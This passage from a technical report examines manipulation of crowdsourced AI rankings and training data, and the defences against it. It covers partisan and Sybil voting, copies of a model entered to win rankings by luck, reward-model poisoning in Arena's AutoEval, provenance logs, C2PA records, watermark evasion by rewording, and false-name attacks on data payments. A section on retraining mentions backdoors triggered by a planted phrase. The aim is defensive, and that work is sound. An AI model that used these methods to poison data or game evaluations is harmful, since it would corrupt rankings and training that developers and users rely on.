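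One defence against strategic votes is to limit how many pairs people can view without voting. If the site required each account to vote on at least half of the pairs it views, the attacker in the earlier simulation would have to cast about 22,500 votes instead of 696, giving the operator much longer records to test. However, votes on other pairs can also help the target by lowering its rivals in the ranking. Many honest visitors also skip voting because they only want an answer, so a strict rule would drive some of them away or make them click at random.

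Fleisig and colleagues also propose looking for voters whose every vote improves the same model's position. An honest person's votes should sometimes help a given model and sometimes hurt it. This check could catch someone who follows the public ranking in most pairs but always votes against the closest rivals of the model they want to promote. It would miss a group that divides the manipulative votes among its members, or a person who manipulates only some of their votes.

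### Copies of a developer's own model

Hays and colleagues studied developers who enter several copies of their own model. The copies are equally good, but each collects different votes, so one will usually score higher than the others by luck. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. Unlike the example with model C, entering copies helps even when a single score per model explains people's preferences perfectly.

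In simulations based on Arena's scores on 1 January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The largest gains came on the Coding, Expert and Multiturn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Copies helped much less on the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair. The top models also gained little, because they had few places left to climb.

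The researchers propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer has to rank its own models in advance, and no model may score higher than one its developer placed above it. Suppose two copies of a model score 1,480 and 1,500. If the developer ranked the first copy higher, the second drops to 1,480 as well. If it ranked the second copy higher, both keep their scores. Either way, the developer's best score is that of the copy it ranked first, so entering another copy doesn't give it another chance at a higher score.

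In the simulations, this removed almost all the benefit of copies, although some models still gained up to two places. The final ranking was also more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ordering their models. The platform doesn't need to know which models are copies, which is useful because a developer can disguise a copy by altering it slightly.

But a developer may have a reason to rank its own models falsely. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one can win a category. If the developer ranked them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model would pull the open one down, so it might rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each category, or ignoring a developer's order where the votes already separate two models clearly.

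Models join a live ranking one at a time, which creates a harder problem. A developer could enter a copy, see how it does, place a new copy above it, and repeat this until one scores well by chance. The rule would need to fix the order before any results arrive, which is difficult when developers release new models every few weeks.

### Arena's rules and its reply to critics

Some of the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* make these manipulations harder. The ranking accepts only "first-party foundation models" that are generally available to the public, so nobody may enter copies of another company's model to influence the order. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, even if the model starts badly. Arena may also retire a model when a newer one in the same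 series arrives.

Developers can test several unreleased model variants under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and withdraw any of them. They might then release whichever variant was luckiest. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested this way as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after release. Hays and colleagues note that luck in private tests gives no advantage if the public score uses only fresh votes. An operator could therefore leave out the earlier votes, but the score would take longer to appear.

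The effect of private testing was a main point of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study by Singh and colleagues. In its published reply, Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as fresh votes accumulate. It rejected a figure of more than 100 points, which came from a simulation in which the critics chose the spread of scores. Arena is right that 11 points is a small difference in quality, equal to winning about 51.6% of the time. But with places three points apart, it could still lift a model three or four places in the weeks after its release, when public interest is highest.

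The critics had also entered identical copies of a model and received different scores, in one case 1,069 and 1,054. Arena replied that this was no evidence of a real difference because the margins of error, around 20 points or more, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection of Hays and colleagues. At the time of their study, Arena's ranking had no ties, so the copy that happened to score higher would appear above the other. Letting models with overlapping margins share a rank would remove much of the benefit of a lucky score.

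Arena now also collects votes from ordinary chats. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of them into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. More genuine votes make every manipulation harder, and people who came only to chat are probably less likely to be partisans. But these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a correction for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit, but the corrections remove an average effect, so they may not fully offset a group of voters with a much stronger preference.

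### Scoring new models from old votes

A new model used to wait days for enough votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates the launch of a faster method, AutoEval, to 30 July 2026. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of past Arena votes. According to Arena, it scores a new model in four steps:

1. It takes real prompts and answers from the live site.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
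3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models and calculates a score in the usual way.

The result is ready in less than an hour. Arena labels it "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted. To test the method, the company trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the live-vote ranking at more than 0.98. When two models were more than ten points apart, AutoEval ranked the better one higher over 90% of the time.

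If partisans cast thousands of fabricated votes for one model, a reward model trained on those votes may learn to prefer that model's writing style, even if the training data omits model names. The developer's next model would then benefit if it writes in the same style, without receiving any fabricated votes itself.

As with other training data, a few hundred fabricated votes would matter most in a narrow area. Suppose 5,000 past comparisons each include one answer with some distinctive feature, and honest voters prefer the answer with the feature half the time. Adding 700 fabricated votes for answers with the feature raises their share of the votes to 56%. If the reward model fully learned this preference, a model whose answers always had the feature could gain about 43 rating points.

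Attackers can also bias rankings through prompts. Fleisig and colleagues warn that if someone fills an arena with prompts that suit one model, later evaluations that reuse those prompts will favour similar models. AutoEval takes its prompts from the live site, so it could inherit this bias even if every past vote were honest. The fourth step places the new model among competitors whose scores come from human votes, so if one competitor's score is inflated, the new model could rank one place too low.

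The 0.98 correlation can't rule out any of this, because it compares AutoEval with votes from the same site. If the same partisans influenced both the training votes and the later ones, the two rankings would agree and both be wrong. Arena's description of AutoEval doesn't discuss manipulated votes. Fresh human votes will correct an inherited error only if the manipulation has stopped.

Arena could measure the risk by adding simulated partisan votes to a copy of the training data, retraining the reward model and checking how much the scores of new models change. It could also compare AutoEval's results with the choices of a few hundred people it has recruited and verified itself. These people would need to judge responses to a fixed set of prompts chosen by Arena, since prompts from the live site could bias both results in the same way.

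## Recording where contributions came from and removing bad ones

Suppose Arena discovers in December that a group of accounts has voted dishonestly since June. It can remove those votes only if it recorded which accounts cast them, and it can correct AutoEval only if it knows which votes trained the reward model. Both corrections depend on *provenance*, the record of who or what produced a contribution, when, how and with what tools. An operator has to collect this record as contributions arrive, because most of it is impossible to reconstruct later.

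### What to record

| Field | Who supplies it | What it lets an operator do after finding a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Platform | Find everything else the account submitted |
| Session (login, device and network) | Platform | Find other accounts on the same device or connection |
| Task version | Platform | Tell bad work from bad instructions |
| Time | Platform | Limit the search to the period of the attack |
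| Tools declared | Contributor | Find other work that relied on a faulty tool |
| Editing history | Platform | Check whether the contributor could have written the answer |
| Payment | Platform and payment company | Find accounts that pay the same person |
| Later reviews | Reviewers | Recheck what a careless or dishonest reviewer approved |

Operators can easily forget to record the task version. Suppose experts disagree with 300 of 1,000 labels, and nearly all 300 come from a version of the task in which a programmer had swapped the two answer buttons. The operator can repair the data by reversing those labels, but without the version number it might ban dozens of honest labellers instead.

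The operator also needs to know which datasets, rankings and models used each contribution. If every dataset release has a number and a fixed list of its contents, the operator can look up which releases contain a bad contribution and which models trained on them.

### How far to trust each field

A contributor's claim to have used no AI is weak evidence because a false claim takes no effort to make. A platform's log showing that 70 words arrived in a single paste is better evidence because it records an observation, although the contributor's browser supplies the data and an agent can imitate human typing. A third party can verify a payment company's receipt because the company keeps its own copy.

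Verifiable records matter most when a labelling company sells data to a client, who can't otherwise tell whether the company has altered its logs. The company can deposit a hash of each day's log with an outside party. A hash is a short code calculated from the log, and editing the log changes the result. The client can later recalculate the hash and compare it with the deposited one. A match shows that nobody has changed the log since the company deposited the hash, though the log could have been wrong from the start.

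Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, propose giving training data more weight when the evidence behind them is stronger, from 0.20 to 0.30 for data backed only by the contributor's word to 0.90 to 0.95 for data that an independent party has reproduced. They chose these values by judgement rather than measurement. When the trust scores were random noise, multiplying them together performed up to 85% worse than Krum, the filter from the hospital experiment, which ignores such scores. Operators should therefore check that a field predicts good work before giving it any weight.

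### Signed content records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for attaching records of origin to files. A camera or program makes statements about a file, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls *assertions*, and signs them cryptographically. An assertion might state that an AI system produced the file. The signature also covers a fingerprint of the file, so verification fails if a protected part of the file changes.

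A valid signature shows who vouched for a statement, but the statement can still be false. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, written for Microsoft, which helped found C2PA. A related specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person sign, which generally indicates that they authorised the work or took part in it. If a labeller retyped a chatbot's answer and signed it as their own, the record would be valid even though its claim of authorship was false.

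Signed records are of little use for labels, because a labeller's choice between two answers is recorded only as a row in the operator's database. A labelling company can sign the dataset it delivers so the client can check that nobody altered it afterwards, but the signature is not evidence of how the labellers worked.

C2PA records are a better fit for written answers. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that these records worked only for text in formats such as Office documents and PDFs. Version 2.4 of the standard, released in April, also covers plain text. The software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* hides the record in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Operators who strip invisible text to protect a screening model would also delete these records, so they should read the records first.

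A missing record is only weak evidence about where a contribution came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the records are optional and that screenshots and most uploads remove them. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), treating a missing record as suspicious would make sense only if all content, human-made or machine-made, carried one. A labelling company could come close to this by making everyone write in its own editor, but its logs would then hold much the same information.

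The standard also has security flaws. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could replace the time on a record without detection, and that checking tools are not required to detect when an issuer has revoked a signer's certificate. Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but months later one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. Records can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, with the file unchanged. Operators should therefore check each record when it arrives and save the result with their own note of the arrival time.

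### Watermarks in text

A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word and normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarked model instead picks using a secret key and the preceding words. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices match it.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic watermarks text from its new models worldwide and is adding the feature to older ones. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes OpenAI's narrower approach. In October, OpenAI announced watermarks for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, but API customers have to switch the watermark on themselves. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use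 OpenAI's detector, so most labelling companies can't check for the mark.

OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. Many labelling answers are also too short for reliable detection. According to the United Nations University, the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content doesn't cover text under 200 tokens.

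Suppose models write 30% of the answers in a pipeline, and the operator can check for watermarks in half of those. The other half come from unmarked models or from companies that don't share their detectors. If the check detects 80% of the watermarks it can look for, an answer with no detected watermark still has a 21% chance of being written by a model. If contributors change a quarter of the words, that chance rises to 28%, close to the original 30%.

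A detected watermark is stronger evidence. In the version with 80% detection, about 94% of the answers that test positive involve a model. But a labeller may have written the answer in Swahili and asked Claude to translate it, in which case Claude produced every English word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that text a person wrote and Claude only cleaned up could also carry the mark, although Anthropic says light proofreading often leaves too little to detect. If the operator allows translation, labellers can explain a positive result by declaring the tools they used. Anthropic's watermark doesn't identify the user, so it can't show that two accounts belong to the same person.

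### Unverified payment proofs in ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a public registry for AI agents that sell services. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can post a rating of it. The registry launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. A reviewer can link a rating to a file that identifies a payment to the agent, but on Base, one of the three blockchains, only 770 of 122,798 ratings had such a file.

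The researchers looked for Sybil attacks by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers who shared a first funder. Flagged reviewers gave 713 of the 770 ratings with a payment proof (92.6%) and the same share of the 121,970 ratings with no evidence of any interaction. Trusting only ratings with a payment proof would therefore not have lowered the share of suspect ratings.

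Some flags may be wrong, because unrelated customers can receive their first money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and categories across many agents, which suggests automation.

The registry never checked the payment field, so a reviewer could enter anything. Still, in 669 of the Base ratings, the field contained a code that matched an actual transaction. In 668 of these, the money went into one shared escrow account, which holds payments until an agent finishes the job. The transaction doesn't identify the agent, so a reviewer could pay for one agent's work and use the receipt to support a rating of another.

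To verify a rating, the registry would have to check that the reviewer had paid the rated agent's registered account before posting it. The registry should also reject any receipt already used to support another rating. The payment system would have to change too, because several agents can share an account and payments into escrow don't include a job number. Few ratings could pass this check now. Even by a cruder test, only 6.2% of Base reviewers had made any payment of the relevant kind during the study.

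Even a verified payment can't prove that an opinion is honest. An agent's owner could pay the agent from a second account, keep the money, and post a high rating. Posting a rating on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent. To limit such self-dealing, Xiong and colleagues recommend capping each funder's influence and making influence more expensive as the sums at stake grow.

### Paying contributors who may use false names

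Some proposals would pay data contributors according to their *Shapley value*, the average amount that a contributor's data add to a model's performance when contributors join in random order. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show how contributors can earn more by using false names. Suppose two people's datasets are worth $1 together and nothing apart, so each person earns 50 cents. If one of them splits their dataset between two accounts, and the buyer needs all three parts, each account earns a third of the dollar, so that person now earns 67 cents for the same data. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also make splitting unprofitable in all cases.

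They propose grouping related data and calculating the value of each group. They tested this on a simple classifier, using eight simulated contributors with 60 examples each. The table shows the attacker's total credit as a multiple of the honest level, averaged over 50 trials.

| How the operator groups the data | Different examples split among three accounts | Duplicated examples spread over several accounts |
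|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| By recorded source | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| By true owner | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Copies of an example keep the same source record, so grouping by source reduces them to one. But if an attacker splits different examples among three accounts, the accounts have no source in common. The researchers knew who owned each account only because they had simulated the owners. A real operator has to infer ownership from payments, devices or identity checks, so even an accurate record of where each example came from can't replace records that link accounts.

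Expensive accounts also make splitting less profitable. If the honest credit is worth $100, splitting between three accounts earns $160, so it loses money once the two extra accounts cost more than $30 each. Splitting between two accounts raised the credit to 1.37 times the honest level, so it loses money once the extra account costs more than $37.

Grouping unrelated people by mistake can increase an attacker's credit. Suppose an operator wrongly groups an attacker with two honest contributors and divides the credit equally among accounts. With one account the attacker gets a third, but with three accounts they get three-fifths. In a simulation with a 40% rate of false matches, equal division raised the attacker's credit to 2.46 times the honest level, more than with no grouping. Dividing the credit by the number of distinct examples more than halved the effect of the false matches.

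These results apply only to payments. If a buyer pays for only one of ten copies of an example but trains on all ten, the example still has ten times the normal influence on the model.

### Responding to a suspected flood

When many fabricated contributions seem to have arrived together, an operator should act in this order:

1. Pause intake from the affected route, such as one invitation link or recruitment agency, and leave the others open.
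2. Quarantine all linked contributions. This means keeping them as evidence but holding them back from datasets, rankings and training.
3. Audit a random sample of the quarantined contributions, along with some ordinary ones for comparison.
4. Recompute labels or rankings without the contributions that fail the audit.
5. Decide whether any model that trained on them needs retraining.
6. Notify everyone who uses the data.
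7. Publish the correction.

Suppose a reviewer notices that one account has marked several plainly false statements as true. The account has submitted 120 labels. Payment records show that seven other accounts send their earnings to the same bank account, and together the eight have submitted 960 labels. Sign-up records show that all eight joined through one invitation link in the same week, along with 32 other accounts that have submitted 3,840 labels. The operator closes the link and quarantines all 4,800 labels.

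Experts then relabel 100 tasks from each group. They disagree with 38 labels from the eight accounts, 11 from the other 32, and 10 from ordinary accounts. The eight clearly differ from the rest. The 32 look normal as a group, but three fake accounts among them would raise the expected number of disagreements only from 10 to about 13. The operator should therefore check a dozen labels from each of the 32 before releasing them. A fake account would average four or five disagreements in a dozen, and an honest one about one.

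If the 32 pass, the operator restores their labels and removes the 960 labels. Suppose each task had three labels and the 960 covered 700 tasks, of which 480 lost one label, 180 lost two and 40 lost all three. Where two labels remain and agree, the operator can keep the answer. The other tasks need new labels.

Xiong and colleagues traced a batch of this kind on Base. One operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the accounts then made no further transactions. An investigator who found any one of the 80 accounts could have used the funding records to find all 800 ratings.

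Removing all of a contributor's output can make sense even when only some of it looks wrong. Zahn and colleagues found that, when single examples were hard to assess, judging data by contributor improved models 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as judging each example separately. The advantage grew as the bad data became harder to detect.

After removing bad contributions, the operator of a ranking has to refit every model's score, and some entries may have no data left. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had none left, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum. Among the other affected agents on Ethereum, the median score fell by 11 points. The registry should show no score for agents with no remaining ratings, because a zero would look like a bad rating.

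### Deciding whether to retrain a model

Deleting labels from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Even as a tiny share of the training data, the 960 bad labels could do damage if they all concern one narrow subject.

The developer can test whether the quarantined contributions harmed the model by repeating the affected training stage without them and comparing the two models on the subjects they cover. If the bad labels look like random guesses and the two models behave alike, the developer can reasonably keep the original model.

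If the contributions seem to have a deliberate aim, such as when the labels all favour one brand or an odd phrase keeps appearing in the prompts, the developer should replace the model even if tests find nothing. A backdoor may activate only when a prompt contains the exact phrase. The developer can resume training from a copy saved before the labels were used. If the labels also trained a reward model, the developer has to check every model trained on its scores.

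Clients need the identifiers of the removed contributions and the numbers of the releases that contain them to run the same comparison on their own models. A client who is about to start an expensive training run should get a warning as soon as the quarantine begins, even though the audit may later clear the data.

The public correction should give the dates, the number of contributions removed, and the results before and after. It can leave out the signal that exposed the batch, so that the attacker doesn't learn what to avoid. The operator should keep the old release available with a warning, because researchers may need it to check results they have already published.

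### The privacy cost of detailed logs

The records that make tracing possible also show when people work, what devices they use and how much they are paid. A thief could misuse these records in much the same way as the identity documents discussed earlier.

Much of the tracing depends only on whether two values match, so the operator can replace each bank account number or device identifier with a code calculated using a secret key. In the example, the eight accounts would still share a code, but someone who stole the log without the key couldn't read the bank details. A hash without a key gives much less protection, because a thief can hash every possible account number and look for a match.

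The operator can also delete the most intrusive records early. For example, it could keep keystroke and network details for 90 days, but keep the codes and dataset lists for as long as anyone uses the data. A fabricated batch discovered after six months would then be harder to trace. An operator whose past incidents all surfaced within 60 days would struggle to justify keeping keystroke records for a year.

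Privacy and verification don't always conflict. C2PA's designers made checks for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, since asking an online service about a certificate can reveal what someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that lists of revoked certificates, which the standard forbids, offer much better privacy because a user can download the whole list and search it without telling anyone.

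ERC-8004 makes its ratings public, and payments on the same networks are public too. This allowed outside researchers to find suspicious groups, but it also lets anyone trace an honest reviewer's payments. A labelling company could get much of the same scrutiny by giving an independent auditor access to its coded logs instead of publishing them.
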